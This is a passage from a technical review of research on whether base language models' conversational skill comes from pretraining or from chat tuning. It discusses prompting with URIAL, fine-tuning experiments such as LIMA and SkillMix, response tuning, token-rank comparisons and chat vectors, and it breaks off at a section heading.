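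Once the demonstrations include follow-ups, a base model's score drops about as much from the first turn to the second as a chat model's does. With the best two-turn prompt, Llama-3.1-8B goes from 7.22 to 6.71, a drop of 0.51, while its chat version drops by 0.54. Mistral-7B-v0.2 drops by 0.89 with the prompt, and its chat version drops by 0.85. The base models still trail their chat versions by around a point on both turns, so the remaining gap looks like a general difference in answer quality, with little that is specific to conversation.

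This is fairly good evidence that conversational ability comes from pretraining, because three invented conversations can't have taught the model much about the 80 test conversations. But in each of the three, GPT-4o, a chat model, answers a follow-up question, and the base model may be copying the general form of such answers. It's unclear from these results whether the examples only signaled to the model that a conversation continues or also taught it how to continue one.

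The percentages are also rough. Zhao and colleagues tried only a few two-turn prompts and chose the best by its score on the same 80 follow-ups, which slightly inflates its result. But they searched for good demonstrations only in the single-turn case, testing 100 candidates as a fourth demonstration and then repeating the process for a fifth and a sixth. That search raised Llama-3.1-8B's first-turn score from 6.95 to 7.81, and the recovered share of the first-turn gap from 35% to 77%. Some of this gain must come from fitting the prompt to the benchmark, although the new prompts also helped somewhat on AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test of 805 single requests. A similar search for two-turn demonstrations might well raise the 60% recovered on follow-ups.

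### Decoding settings and the bare model

At each step a language model gives every possible next token a raw score, $z_i$, and a decoding rule turns the scores into a choice. The most important setting is the temperature, $T$. The software picks token $i$ with probability

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}},$$

so a high temperature gives unlikely tokens more of a chance, and as $T$ approaches zero the software always takes the top-scoring token. A second setting, top-p, can exclude the least likely tokens altogether. A repetition penalty lowers the scores of tokens that have already appeared.

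URIAL uses a temperature of zero and a repetition penalty of 1.15, while MT-Bench normally varies the temperature by topic and uses no penalty. Zhao and colleagues found that these settings greatly affect a base model's scores. With URIAL's settings, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.61 on opening requests without any demonstrations and 7.00 with the URIAL prompt. Its scores were much more sensitive to temperature than those of the chat version, which did about equally well at every setting. With the URIAL prompt, the base model's scores were stable except at a temperature of 1 with sampling from the full range of tokens.

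It seems that the base model's most probable reply is often decent, but many of the less probable replies are bad. Tuning makes the whole range more reliable. This helps in conversation, where a strange sentence in one answer becomes part of the history for the next, but it is different from adding a skill. The decoding experiments cover only first-turn scores, so it is unknown how much temperature affects follow-ups.

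The repetition penalty may exaggerate the second-turn gap. In their main comparisons, Zhao and colleagues applied it to base models but not chat models. Follow-ups often ask the model to revise or extend its earlier answer, which means reusing words, and common versions of the penalty discourage reusing words from the prompt. Nobody has measured this effect. The penalty can't explain the advantage of two-turn demonstrations, though, because those prompts used the same penalty.

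A bigger problem for the calculation is that Zhao and colleagues describe the bare model as having "no prompt" but don't state which headings or speaker labels, if any, marked its turns. If the bare model had labels, then it already had part of a chat template, and the shares above measure only what the rest of the prompt added. Suppose Llama-3.1-8B scored 5.17 with labels and would have scored 3 without them. URIAL's share would then be 49% instead of 5%, and the share for the best two-turn prompt would be 78%.

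Labeling the parts of a prompt seems to improve a base model's replies considerably. In *How Far Can In-Context Alignment Go?*, Huang and colleagues gave Llama 2 base models single requests with nothing added, and the 7-billion-parameter model averaged 1.91 out of 5. Adding only query and answer headings raised the average to 2.60. In a pilot test, the same model produced repetitive, meaningless text when given only the question, but replied sensibly when the question was placed between the markers of a common chat template. The model didn't stop on its own, so the software had to cut the text off at the closing marker.

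Small changes in labelling can also stop a model from answering. Huang and colleagues gave the 70-billion-parameter model URIAL's system prompt, with plain labels in place of the usual headings and no demonstrations. On 161 of 200 requests, it skipped the answer and began writing another query, so the software recorded an empty reply. The 7- and 13-billion-parameter models did not have this problem with the same prompt. A larger model can evidently fail at turn-taking for reasons largely unrelated to whether it understands the user.

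### A small chat model against a large base model

Huang and colleagues also ran MT-Bench, and they are more pessimistic about prompting. They compared Llama 2 models with raw input, with URIAL, and with whichever variant of URIAL had done best on single requests. They also tuned the base models themselves. One set of tuned models used the 1,000 examples that Zhou and colleagues had collected for *LIMA*, and another used about 56,000 examples from Alpaca, a set of machine-written requests with answers from GPT-4. Their second-turn scores were:

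| Llama 2 version | 7B | 13B | 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base, raw input | 1.74 | 2.05 | 2.88 |
| Base, URIAL | 2.31 | 2.78 | 4.34 |
| Base, best variant on single requests | 2.16 | 2.66 | 4.91 |
| Tuned on LIMA's examples | 2.61 | 2.78 | 3.50 |
| Tuned on Alpaca | 2.59 | 2.68 | 3.03 |
| Meta's chat version | 4.88 | 5.05 | 5.98 |

The researchers stress that even the 7-billion-parameter chat model beats the prompted 70-billion-parameter base model. The chat model scores higher on the average of both turns (5.71 to 5.68), but the base model scores higher on follow-ups alone (4.91 to 4.88). Both differences are far too small to be meaningful, so the models are tied. A tie with a model a tenth of its size is still a poor result for the base model, but it had two handicaps. The demonstrations in its prompt were all single exchanges, and for at least their first experiments, the researchers had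 compressed it to 4 bits per weight to save memory, which can reduce quality.

Prompting helps larger models more. By the same formula as before, URIAL recovers 18% of the second-turn gap at 7 billion parameters, 24% at 13 billion and 47% at 70 billion. The best variant recovers 65% at 70 billion. These shares use the score with raw input as the baseline, so they aren't comparable with those for Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B-v0.2.

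At 70 billion parameters, prompting the base model recovers considerably more of the gap than tuning it on LIMA's examples, which recovers only 20%, or on Alpaca, which recovers 5%. The Alpaca model scores 6.64 on opening requests, practically equal to the chat version's 6.65, but only 3.03 on follow-ups, about half the chat version's score. Alpaca consists of single requests, and a model tuned on them may have learned to treat each message as separate, much as a base model apparently does with URIAL. Another possible cause is that Huang and colleagues limited the Alpaca training texts to 512 tokens, and many MT-Bench conversations are longer than that by the second turn. Tuning on single requests does not always fail in this way, since Zhao and colleagues improved second-turn scores by doing it with SkillMix.

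On the second turn, the LIMA models score as well as the Alpaca models or better at every size, despite being trained on less than a fiftieth as many examples. The Alpaca models have higher averages only because they score better on opening requests. Huang and colleagues suggest from those averages that the quantity of training data matters more than its quality in multi-turn dialogue, but their own second-turn scores don't support this.

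Another of their tests suggests that part of the follow-up gap comes from a general difficulty with following constraints, rather than from conversation itself. IF-Eval contains 541 single-turn requests with constraints that a program can check, such as a required length or format. Meta's 7-billion-parameter chat model averages 41.5% on it, compared with 33.9% for the best prompted 70-billion-parameter base model. The 7-billion-parameter base model scores lower with URIAL (20.6%) than with raw input (26.5%). Many MT-Bench follow-ups impose a similar constraint on an earlier answer. A base model that doesn't follow such constraints in a first message will also fail when they come in a second one, even if it keeps track of the conversation perfectly.

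The two papers' scores differ most for Llama-2-70B, the best case for URIAL. Its second-turn score with URIAL is 0.42 below the chat version's in Zhao and colleagues' table and 1.64 below in Huang and colleagues'. The compression, different decoding settings or a different judge could explain the discrepancy. The near-tie between URIAL and the chat version on follow-ups comes from one set of scores that a second team didn't reproduce.

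Nobody appears to have published the same comparison for base models released in 2025 or 2026. Llama-3.1-8B, the newest base model in these experiments, came out in July 2024. Anyone repeating the comparison would need to use the same decoding settings for base and chat models, state the labels, and include multi-turn demonstrations. The results would be harder to interpret than those for Llama 2, because newer base models' pretraining data may include instructions and dialogues.

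## How much fine-tuning it takes to get a conversational model

In 2023, Zhou and colleagues found that 30 example conversations were enough to cut failures in dialogue from 15 in 42 replies to 1 in 46 for LIMA, the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA they tuned on 1,000 examples. They took this as support for the superficial alignment hypothesis. The prompting experiments left it unclear whether example follow-ups signal something to a base model or teach it something. Fine-tuning raises the same question, but researchers can also investigate it by leaving a behavior out of the training examples and checking whether the model learns it anyway.

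### Thirty dialogues

LIMA's original 1,000 examples are all single exchanges. The researchers took 400 from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange, 200 from wikiHow, 150 from a Reddit forum for short fiction and 50 from a research collection of language tasks, and wrote the answers to the other 200 themselves. The set totals about 750,000 tokens, roughly a 500th of Vicuna's fine-tuning data.

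They then held ten live conversations with the model and marked each reply as excellent, pass or fail, with fail meaning that the reply didn't do what the message asked. The model referred back to earlier messages surprisingly well for one tuned on no dialogue. But it failed within three interactions in six of the ten conversations.

For a second version, the researchers wrote ten dialogues and adapted twenty more from comment chains on Stack Exchange. They went back to the base model, tuned it on all 1,030 examples and held ten more conversations based on the same prompts. Their percentages imply these counts:

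| | 1,000 single exchanges | With 30 dialogues added |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 19 (45.2%) | 35 (76.1%) |
| Pass | 8 (19.0%) | 10 (21.7%) |
| Fail | 15 (35.7%) | 1 (2.2%) |
| All replies | 42 | 46 |

When whole conversations were compared, the second version was significantly better in seven and tied in three. If the dialogues had made no difference, a split as lopsided as seven to nothing would occur about once in 64 tries, so luck is unlikely to explain it. Bias is a more serious worry, because the researchers marked the replies themselves and presumably knew which model they were talking to. They had also written or edited all thirty dialogues, so their idea of a good reply may have shaped both the training and the marks.

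The marks also look generous, probably because the ten conversations were fairly easy. When the researchers applied the same three labels to the original LIMA's answers to 50 single requests, 12% were fails and 50% were excellent. The second version did better than that in conversation, and training on thirty dialogues is unlikely to have made follow-ups easier for it than opening requests. If the conversations were easy, the first version's 36% failure rate in them looks worse, since it is about three times its rate on single requests.

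Zhou and colleagues printed one of the conversations for both versions, and it gives some idea of what changed. The user asks a scientist with a time machine where they would go first, then asks for the answer as a fictional essay. The first version chooses the 1969 moon landing. For the essay, it repeats its opening almost word for word and adds that the machine can only reach dates within its lifetime. When the user complains that the landing itself is missing, it repeats the opening again before describing the scene. Asked for a one-sentence summary, it repeats its first sentence and adds a reason. It evidently identified what "it" and "the essay" referred to, and its main difficulty was writing a reply that differed enough from the earlier ones.

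The version with dialogue training chooses ancient Egypt and writes a proper story, in which the traveller shares a meal with the pharaoh's adviser. It then proposes a title about ancient astronauts and aliens, neither of which appears in the story. When the user points this out, the model agrees but keeps defending the title. So this version writes better replies but isn't obviously better at keeping track of its own story. The comparison rests on one pair of excerpts, from conversations that diverged after the first reply.

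Before the model was trained on the thirty dialogues, 27 of its 42 replies were already acceptable. Those 27 were due to pretraining, the 1,000 single exchanges, or both, so the dialogues can explain only the later improvement.

### Tuning on single requests can improve follow-ups

Zhao and colleagues provide a better test of what single exchanges contribute. They tuned Mistral-7B-v0.2 and Llama-3.1-8B on as few as 3 and as many as 4,000 examples from SkillMix, which contains no follow-ups. They compared each tuned model with a base model given the same number of SkillMix examples in its prompt, up to as many as would fit. They repeated each training run with five random seeds for Mistral and three for Llama.

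The second-turn score fell as the prompts grew longer but rose as the training set grew. With enough training examples, Mistral's score came close to that of its official chat version.

A general difference in answer quality can't explain fine-tuning's advantage on follow-up requests. On opening requests, Mistral did equally well with prompting and fine-tuning up to 50 examples. Llama did better with prompting between 3 and 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to match the best prompted score. Yet the fine-tuned Llama was consistently ahead on follow-ups, including at example counts where its opening answers were worse.

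The most likely reason is that unrelated exchanges in a prompt lead the model to treat the next message as unrelated too, whereas fine-tuning presents each exchange as a separate text. Fine-tuning can therefore teach the model what a good answer looks like without implying anything about how a second message relates to the first. The model has to rely on its pretraining alone for that relationship. Zhao and colleagues conclude more generally that prompted models overfit to the style of the examples, while tuned models generalise better.

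If that is right, these curves are stronger evidence for pretraining than LIMA's thirty dialogues, because here the tuning included no follow-ups. Part of the rise must still come from better answers in general, since first-turn scores also rose.

It is harder to explain why tuning on single exchanges worked so much better for Zhao and colleagues than elsewhere. LIMA, also tuned on single exchanges, failed in over a third of its replies, and the Llama 2 models that Huang and colleagues tuned on Alpaca did badly on follow-ups. Better examples could explain some of the difference, since scores fell on both turns when Zhao and colleagues replaced SkillMix with Evol-Instruct, a lower-quality set. Their base models were also newer and may have been pretrained on more dialogue or instructions. MT-Bench conversations are also only two turns long, while LIMA's averaged more than four replies.

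The two papers also disagree about whether more data helps. Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on Stack Exchange examples and had ChatGPT grade its answers. Using up to sixteen times as many examples did not improve the grade, but filtering them for quality raised it by half a point on a six-point scale. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, scores kept rising up to 4,000 examples. The examples may explain the difference, because SkillMix combines different skills, and Zhou and colleagues found that varied requests helped. However, they tested quantity only on single requests, so their result is weak evidence about how more data affects follow-ups.

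### The same conversations, five sizes of model

With much more dialogue training, the size of the base model becomes important. Chen and colleagues tuned five Pythia models, from 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters, on each of three public datasets: Dolly, which contains single exchanges written by people; Open Assistant, which contains conversations written by volunteers; and ShareGPT, which contains users' conversations with ChatGPT. They sampled 10,000 conversations from each and tested the models on held-out examples from the same dataset. GPT-4's average marks for two of the four skills were as follows:

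| Parameters | Turn-taking, base | Turn-taking, tuned | Reference resolution, base | Reference resolution, tuned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160 million | 1.02 | 2.29 | 1.00 | 1.37 |
| 410 million | 1.24 | 5.08 | 1.10 | 3.85 |
| 1.4 billion | 1.11 | 6.36 | 1.03 | 5.72 |
| 2.8 billion | 1.79 | 6.50 | 1.39 | 6.31 |
| 6.9 billion | 1.82 | 7.25 | 1.56 | 7.09 |

One argument for tuning is that making the base models 43 times larger raises their turn-taking score by only 0.80, while tuning the largest one raises it by 5.43. Chen and colleagues conclude that the gains from tuning "decisively outweigh" those from size alone.

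The smallest model trained on the same conversations as the largest and gained only 1.27 points for turn-taking and 0.37 for reference resolution. This can be read as evidence for pretraining, since the gains would probably be larger if the skill came from the conversations themselves. Chen and colleagues also found that tuning slightly lowered the models' average on standard tests of knowledge and reasoning, which fits the view that tuning mainly changes how a model presents what it has already learned. In their introduction, they write that fine-tuning merely "activates" skills from pretraining.

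Neither interpretation is well supported, because a larger network has learned more from pretraining and can probably also learn more from any given set of examples. All the Pythia models were trained on the same text in the same order, so the pretraining data can't explain the gap, but prior knowledge and capacity to learn still vary together. Pythia's developers published copies of each model saved at many points during pretraining. Fine-tuning early, middle and late copies of a single model size would be a much cleaner test, because capacity would stay fixed while prior knowledge varied.

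The base models' marks may also be low simply because the models repeat themselves. On Dolly, the number of distinct words in the 410-million-parameter base model's replies was 27% of the reply length, compared with 82% for the human answers. Tuning raised the model's share to 76%. Chen and colleagues found that this ratio, together with a simple measure of how much the reply reuses the user's words, accounts for about half of the variation in turn-taking marks ($R^2 = 0.51$). A repetition penalty like URIAL's might therefore have raised the base models' marks considerably without tuning.

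The apparent effect of tuning depends on the automatic judge, and it is much smaller with UniEval, an older evaluator, than with GPT-4. UniEval scores how well a reply fits the message before it on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest base model already gets 0.89, and tuning raises this to 0.96. GPT-4's score for rhetorical structure, which covers much the same quality, rises from 1.96 to 6.67. GPT-4 is probably more accurate, since Chen and colleagues found some plainly incoherent replies with high UniEval scores.

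#### Why the four marks can't separate the four skills

The four marks GPT-4 gives rise and fall almost together, and it also confuses the skills in its written explanations. When it gives high marks for reference resolution, it praises how well the response follows the conventions of dialogue, though the two should have little to do with each other.

The marks correlate strongly even when each is requested separately. Chen and colleagues also used Themis, an evaluator built on an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3, which rates one quality at a time. Its ratings correlate with each other at between 0.83 and 0.93. Themis's rating for maintaining context correlates with GPT-4's mark for reference resolution at 0.67, and so does its rating for how natural the reply sounds. If the two judges were measuring specific skills, the first correlation should be higher, because maintaining context and resolving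 references both involve using earlier messages. Both judges seem to be giving something close to a single overall grade for every quality.

There is one hint of a real difference. After tuning, the 410-million-parameter model scores 5.08 for turn-taking but only 3.85 for reference resolution, and by 6.9 billion parameters the gap has almost closed. We would expect this if small models can learn the form of a turn from examples but need more from pretraining before they can follow references. Chen and colleagues give a more mundane explanation, that small models improve at turn-taking mainly because they stop repeating themselves.

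### Tuning on answers without the questions

In 2024, two groups independently tried leaving out the user's requests and training only on the assistant's answers, a method called response tuning. For a request $x$ and its answer $y$, ordinary supervised fine-tuning minimises $-\log p_\theta(y \mid x)$, while response tuning minimises $-\log p_\theta(y)$. This teaches the model what assistants' answers look like, but no training example pairs an answer with a request. The researchers still give the model requests at test time.

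Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, did this with LIMA's 1,030 answers. They tested the models on single requests from AlpacaEval, where a language model judges which of two answers is better and a correction removes its preference for length. The opponent was always the same base model tuned normally on LIMA, so 50% would mean equal quality. They also tried tuning on one narrow task at a time, with requests included:

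| Tuning data | Examples | Llama-2-7B, win rate | OLMo-7B, win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| LIMA's answers, no requests | 1,030 | 43.3% | 43.7% |
| Maths word problems | 1,000 | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 571 | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Python code | 374 | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| Recipes | 1,000 | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 1,000 | 2.1% | 6.3% |

Response tuning achieves most of the effect of normal tuning, and little of this seems to depend on answers that reveal the question. Slightly under 10% of LIMA's answers begin by restating what the user asked. When Hewitt and colleagues used an approximate method to remove these restatements and repeated the comparison on OLMo, response tuning won 43.3% of the time against normal tuning, almost the same as before. Replacing "user" and "assistant" in the chat template with "A" and "B" also made little difference.

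Models tuned on one narrow task mostly followed other kinds of request in an ordinary way, even though training on poems, for example, doesn't teach a model to answer a history question in prose. A model tuned on maths problems often showed only a small trace of its training, such as a row of hash signs and a number at the end of an answer about something else. The exception was chess. Models tuned on it answered almost everything with a chess game, so not all tuning will make a base model follow instructions.

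An, Kim and Kim (2024), in *Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models*, tested response tuning on newer base models and had people judge the results. Across three training sets, people accepted an average of 90% of the answers from Gemma-2-9B and 84% of those from the smaller Gemma-2-2B. In another experiment, the researchers added refusals to the training answers but left out the harmful requests that had prompted them. The tuned models then refused harmful requests much more often, even though their training never paired those requests with refusals. Their refusal rates approached those of models trained on both the requests and the refusals. However, the refusals explained which policy applied, so they carried some information about what to refuse.

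Training on requests as well as responses still helps, mainly with precision. On a benchmark that splits each request into separate requirements, Llama-3.1-8B met 77% of them after normal tuning and 69% after response tuning. When asked for exam questions followed by keywords in brackets, separated by semicolons, the response-tuned model put the keywords first and separated them with commas. Follow-ups in MT-Bench often require this kind of exact change, so this weakness could matter in conversation.

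Demonstrations in a prompt also work without the questions. When Zhao and colleagues removed the questions from URIAL's three demonstrations and kept the answers, Mistral-7B-v0.2 scored 6.94 on opening requests, compared with 6.99 with the full prompt and 6.52 with no demonstrations. Keeping the questions and removing the answers lowered the score to 5.90.

These results extend an older finding about instruction tuning. In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) trained models on instructions that listed only the permitted outputs, or on examples with wrong answers. These models did about as well as normally tuned ones. With little training data, normal tuning raised exact matches on classification tasks from 30% to 43%, while guessing at random among the permitted answers scored 42.6%. Learning which answers were permitted could therefore account for nearly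 all of the gain, without any better understanding of the tasks.

#### What the base model can do before any tuning

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that base models already connect requests to suitable answers, but give all such answers too little probability to produce them. A base model might consider a recipe a better reply to a request for tiramisu than a poem would be, and still think it most likely that the next line is a request for cake. To check this, they took pairs of requests and answers from Alpaca and tested how often a model satisfies

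$$p_\theta(y \mid x) > p_\theta(y' \mid x),$$

where $y$ is the right answer to request $x$ and $y'$ is the answer to some other request. Llama-2-7B did so 80.4% of the time before tuning and 77.4% after tuning on LIMA. For OLMo-7B the figures were 74.5% and 74.3%. Chance would give 50%. Because the test involves no tuning or demonstrations, it is direct evidence about the base model. But it's a fairly easy test, since a model can often pick the right answer by its topic alone.

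They then tried to get answers out of Llama-2-7B without training it at all. At each step, they multiplied the base model's probability for each possible token by a second probability that came from three handwritten rules:

$$p(w \mid x) \propto p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\; p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x).$$

The first rule steadily raises the probability of ending the answer as it gets longer. The second raises or lowers the probability of 15 chosen words by fixed amounts. For instance, it discourages the angle bracket used in the template's markers and the word "I", which the base model tended to use to start mistaken refusals. The third penalises any word already used in the answer. With all three rules, the model won 24.4% of comparisons, about as many as after tuning on maths problems or poems. Without the first rule, it won 10.4%.

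The rules contain no facts, example answers or information about what any request means, but they include some human judgement, because the researchers adjusted them by hand on a separate set of requests. Much of what they add is the ability to end a response, the part of conversation that most clearly needs something beyond pretraining.

One objection is that developers may have included instruction data in pretraining, in which case the base models had already had some tuning. Hewitt and colleagues therefore used OLMo, whose developers did not intentionally include any such data. It behaved much like Llama 2.

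Both groups ran these tests on single requests, so the results apply to conversation only by analogy. In a follow-up, the model must connect its answer to the whole conversation so far, and picking the right topic helps little when every candidate answer is about the same essay. The rule against repeating words, like URIAL's repetition penalty, could also do harm when the user asks for a revision.

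### Does learning quickly mean the skill was already there?

The argument from small data is that LIMA's base model must already have been able to converse, because LIMA conversed well with only thirty dialogues in its fine-tuning data, too few to teach a model this skill.

LIMA contains a counterexample to this kind of argument. The end-of-turn token that Zhou and colleagues added didn't exist during pretraining, yet about a thousand examples were enough to teach the model to use it. A defender of the argument could reply that the base model could already predict where an answer was likely to end, and tuning only attached a new token to that prediction. This is plausible, but the dispute then becomes whether the ability in question is predicting where a turn should end or actually ending it there.

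A model could learn conversation as a whole in a similar way. A base model can already follow pronouns through a novel, continue an interview and produce a second draft of a paragraph. Thirty dialogues might activate a conversational skill it already has, or teach it to combine those separate skills for the first time. In both cases, the model would learn quickly and behave the same way afterwards, so we can't tell from the number of examples which happened. Zhou and colleagues also report that as few as six examples can determine whether a model is able to write text with a complex structure, and the same two explanations apply.

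The content missing from the fine-tuning examples is more informative than the number of examples. If a model gets better at follow-ups after fine-tuning on none, it must have learned how a second message relates to a first during pretraining, the only other place it could have. The SkillMix curves are therefore the best evidence for pretraining among these experiments, although they cover only two-turn conversations and two base models. Response tuning supports the same conclusion for single requests. The Pythia results also show that a weak base model gains little even from thousands of conversations, though the caveat about capacity applies.

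An experiment like the poetry one could test the remaining possibility, that the model learns a new combination of skills from a few dialogues. Researchers could tune a base model on dialogues whose follow-ups are all of one kind, such as requests to shorten the previous answer, and then test it on corrections, changes of subject and questions about something said five messages earlier. If the model handled only requests to shorten, the dialogues would have taught it a specific habit. If it also handled the other kinds, it would be hard to argue that thirty dialogues had taught it to do so.

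## Comparing base and chat models word by word and internally

In prompting and fine-tuning experiments, researchers judge a model by its replies. They can also compare a base model directly with its chat version, in the words each is likely to produce, in their weights, or in their internal activity as they process text. If tuning teaches a model to converse, it must change some of these. However, most of these comparisons use single requests, so they are better evidence about answering questions than about conversation.

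### Ranking the chat model's words

Lin and colleagues made such a comparison before they designed URIAL. They gave a chat model a single request and had it write an answer, always choosing its most probable next token. Then they went back through the answer one position at a time. At each position, they gave the base model the request and everything the chat model had written so far, and checked how highly the base model ranked the token that the chat model wrote next. If $q$ is the request and $o_t$ is the chat model's token at position $t$, the base rank is

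$$\eta_t = \text{rank of } o_t \text{ under } P_{\text{base}}(\,\cdot \mid q, o_1, \dots, o_{t-1}).$$

A position is unshifted if the rank is 1, meaning the base model would have chosen the same token. It is marginal if the rank is 2 or 3, and shifted if the rank is 4 or more.

Across 1,000 requests, 77.7% of the tokens in Llama-2-7B-chat's answers were unshifted, and 92.2% were unshifted or marginal. The researchers put the shifted share at 5% to 7% for three pairs of models: Llama-2-7B with its chat version, Llama-2-7B with Vicuna-7B, and Mistral-7B with its chat version. (The range must be approximate, since 92.2% leaves 7.8%.)

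The shifted tokens mostly related to style and safety, such as "Thank", "However", "Here", "cannot" and the beginnings of apologies. In one example where the answer is the Chihuahua, the breed's name and the details of its size were at unshifted positions. The two models' predictions also became more alike as an answer went on. After about the fifth token, the chat model's choice was on average among the base model's top five, and near the end the base model often gave it a probability close to 1.

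One difference Lin and colleagues noticed is that chat models often encourage the user to ask more. Tuning seems to strengthen this small kind of initiative, although inviting further questions is much easier than noticing that a request is ambiguous and asking what it means.

### What the chat model's words give away

These figures are reasonable evidence that the facts in a chat model's answers come from pretraining. They are weaker evidence that conversational ability does too, because the base model predicts each word from the chat model's text rather than its own, so a bad choice at one position doesn't affect the next.

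In the Nairobi example, the user's follow-up was "How many people live there?" If the chat model's reply begins "Nairobi has a population of about", the base model can supply the number without identifying what "there" refers to. The chat model already identified it in the first word, "Nairobi", which is only one position in the average.

If the base model generated text on its own, it would diverge from the chat model's text almost immediately. If its top choice matched the chat model's 77.7% of the time, independently at each position, the chance of matching for 20 tokens in a row would be $0.777^{20}$, or about 0.6%. The true chance is probably lower, because the disagreements are concentrated near the start. The base model's own answer might be just as good, but the high overlap doesn't show that.

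At a rate of 6%, a 200-token answer contains about 12 shifted positions, and any of them could change what follows. For example, a reply that opens with "Here" is more likely to deliver what the user asked for than one that opens by repeating the question. The marker that ends a turn is only one token in 200, so a base model could fail to produce it every time and still agree with the chat model at 99.5% of positions.

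Lin and colleagues note that a base model can write a fluent answer once it has an opening such as "Thank you for asking! The". The same opening may work for nearly all single requests, but in a conversation, the word that determines how the answer continues may depend on something the user said four messages earlier, so no fixed opening could supply it. The 1,000 requests included no follow-ups, so the comparison can't measure how often this happens.

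*Sparse but Critical* (2026) tests more directly what a few tokens can do, by comparing models before and after reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. The researchers had one model write a solution and substituted the other model's choices at selected tokens. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, inserting the tuned model's tokens into the base model's solutions gradually raised accuracy to about the tuned model's level. The reverse substitution lowered accuracy almost steadily towards the base model's level.

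Training on maths problems is very different from chat tuning, so the result may not carry over. But the same method would work well for studying how models answer users' follow-up questions. Researchers could let a base model write the reply, insert the chat model's tokens only where the two models strongly disagree, and see which insertions fix a bad reply. If inserting "Here" and "Sure" were enough, tuning would mainly be providing a cue, but if the necessary tokens were the ones that identify what the user is referring to, some of the model's ability to track references would come from tuning.

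### Can a base model reproduce a chat model's answers?

One way to avoid the problem of borrowed words is to have the base model write whole answers and compare them with the chat model's. Lake, Choi and Durrett (2025) did this in *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* with the 7-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2 and Mistral. They used 434 short questions on controversial topics and 50 open-ended questions from LIMA's data, such as how to manage one's time better.

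They first looked for useful information that tuning had removed. When the Llama 2 base model's answer contained material missing from the chat model's, the base model's answer was usually unhelpful. The chat model also tended to combine points in one long answer that the base model spread over several samples. For example, it gave both sides of a controversial question far more often than the base model, which usually argued for one side at a time.

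Next, they tried to make the base models imitate the chat models. They measured the similarity of two answers by their shared vocabulary:

$$J(A, B) = \frac{|A \cap B|}{|A \cup B|},$$

where $A$ and $B$ are the sets of word stems in each answer. A chat model asked the same question twice will use different words, so a perfect imitation wouldn't score 1. The sensible target is how similar the chat model's answers are to each other, which for Llama-2-7B-chat was 0.34 on the open-ended questions and 0.36 on the controversial ones. With the best prompt, the base model's answers reached 0.33 and 0.31.

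The best prompt, which produced this apparent near-complete success, included GPT-4's summary of the chat model's own answer to the question, so the base model had help choosing what to say. The comparison may also favour the base model because its score appears to come from the closest of its five answers, while the chat model's is an average over pairs. With URIAL's ordinary prompt and no summary, Llama-2-7B's answers were about half as long as the chat model's, and GPT-4 graded them 4.34 out of 5 for helpfulness on the open-ended questions, compared with 4.94 for the chat model's.

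Lake and colleagues argue that if a prompt in ordinary language can consistently bring out an ability, it is reasonable to say that the model has it. This seems right for prompts that only demonstrate a style, but less convincing for a prompt that outlines the answer, since selecting the content is part of answering well. An outline would give away even more in conversation, where a summary of the correct reply to "Can you make it shorter?" would reveal what "it" was. The experiment shows that base models can express much of what chat models express, but because all of the questions were single-turn, it does not show whether base models could work out what a follow-up calls for.

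### Adding the effect of tuning to another model

The clearest case in which tuning seems to supply a conversational skill comes from arithmetic on weights. Huang, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Chat Vector*, who are a different team from the Huang and colleagues who tested URIAL on Llama 2, subtracted the weights of a base model from those of its chat version:

$$\tau = \theta_{\text{chat}} - \theta_{\text{base}}.$$

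The result, $\tau$, is the chat vector, which contains the change that tuning made to each weight in the model. The researchers then added it to another model with the same architecture, giving $\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{other}} + \tau$. The other model had usually started from the same base and then had further pretraining in a new language.

For their main experiments, they trained Llama-2-13B on another 3.1 billion tokens of text in Traditional Chinese. Some versions also had supervised fine-tuning on about 80,000 Chinese requests and answers, all of them single exchanges. GPT-4 graded each version's answers to 80 questions in Chinese from 0 to 10:

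| Starting model | Later steps | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 base | Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.13 |
| Llama 2 chat | Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning | 6.46 |
| Llama 2 base | Chinese pretraining, chat vector | 7.03 |
| Llama 2 base | Chinese pretraining, fine-tuning, chat vector | 7.37 |

Adding the vector worked better than fine-tuning in Chinese, even though Meta had tuned Llama 2 largely in English. It also worked better than training the chat model further in Chinese, probably because that training undid some of the chat tuning.

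Those scores are for single questions. To illustrate multi-turn ability, the researchers show one conversation in which the user tells the model to remember the phrase "lightning bolt". The model that started from Llama 2 chat and then had Chinese pretraining and fine-tuning does not retain the instruction. The model that started from the base and had the chat vector added last retains the phrase. The researchers conclude that the vector gives multi-turn ability to models that lacked it.

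This points towards tuning because the vector contains only the changes that Meta's supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning made to the weights. Both models had the same original pretraining and the same kinds of Chinese pretraining and single-turn examples, so these can't easily explain why only one remembered. The main difference is that one model had the full effect of chat tuning at the end, while the other had only what survived of it.

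The evidence is still weak because one conversation can't show how often either model remembers. It also lacks the most useful comparison, which is the same conversation with the fine-tuned Chinese model before the researchers added the vector. If that model also remembered the phrase, the vector would be unnecessary. If it forgot, the cause might be the 80,000 single exchanges used for fine-tuning, much as tuning on Alpaca's single requests seems to have left Llama 2 models poor at follow-ups. The vector would then be repairing damage from fine-tuning, and the base model might have been able to remember all along.

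The effect of a chat vector also depends on the model it is added to. Chinese-LLaMA-13B scored 4.61 with half of the vector and 7.07 with the whole vector. After Chinese fine-tuning, it scored 7.89 with half and 7.86 with the whole. The same change in weights can therefore have very different effects, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that the vector is a self-contained skill. The vector also transfers unwanted behavior. With the whole vector and no fine-tuning, Chinese-LLaMA-13B gave Chinese answers to only about a fifth of a set of safety questions.

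### Which layers change

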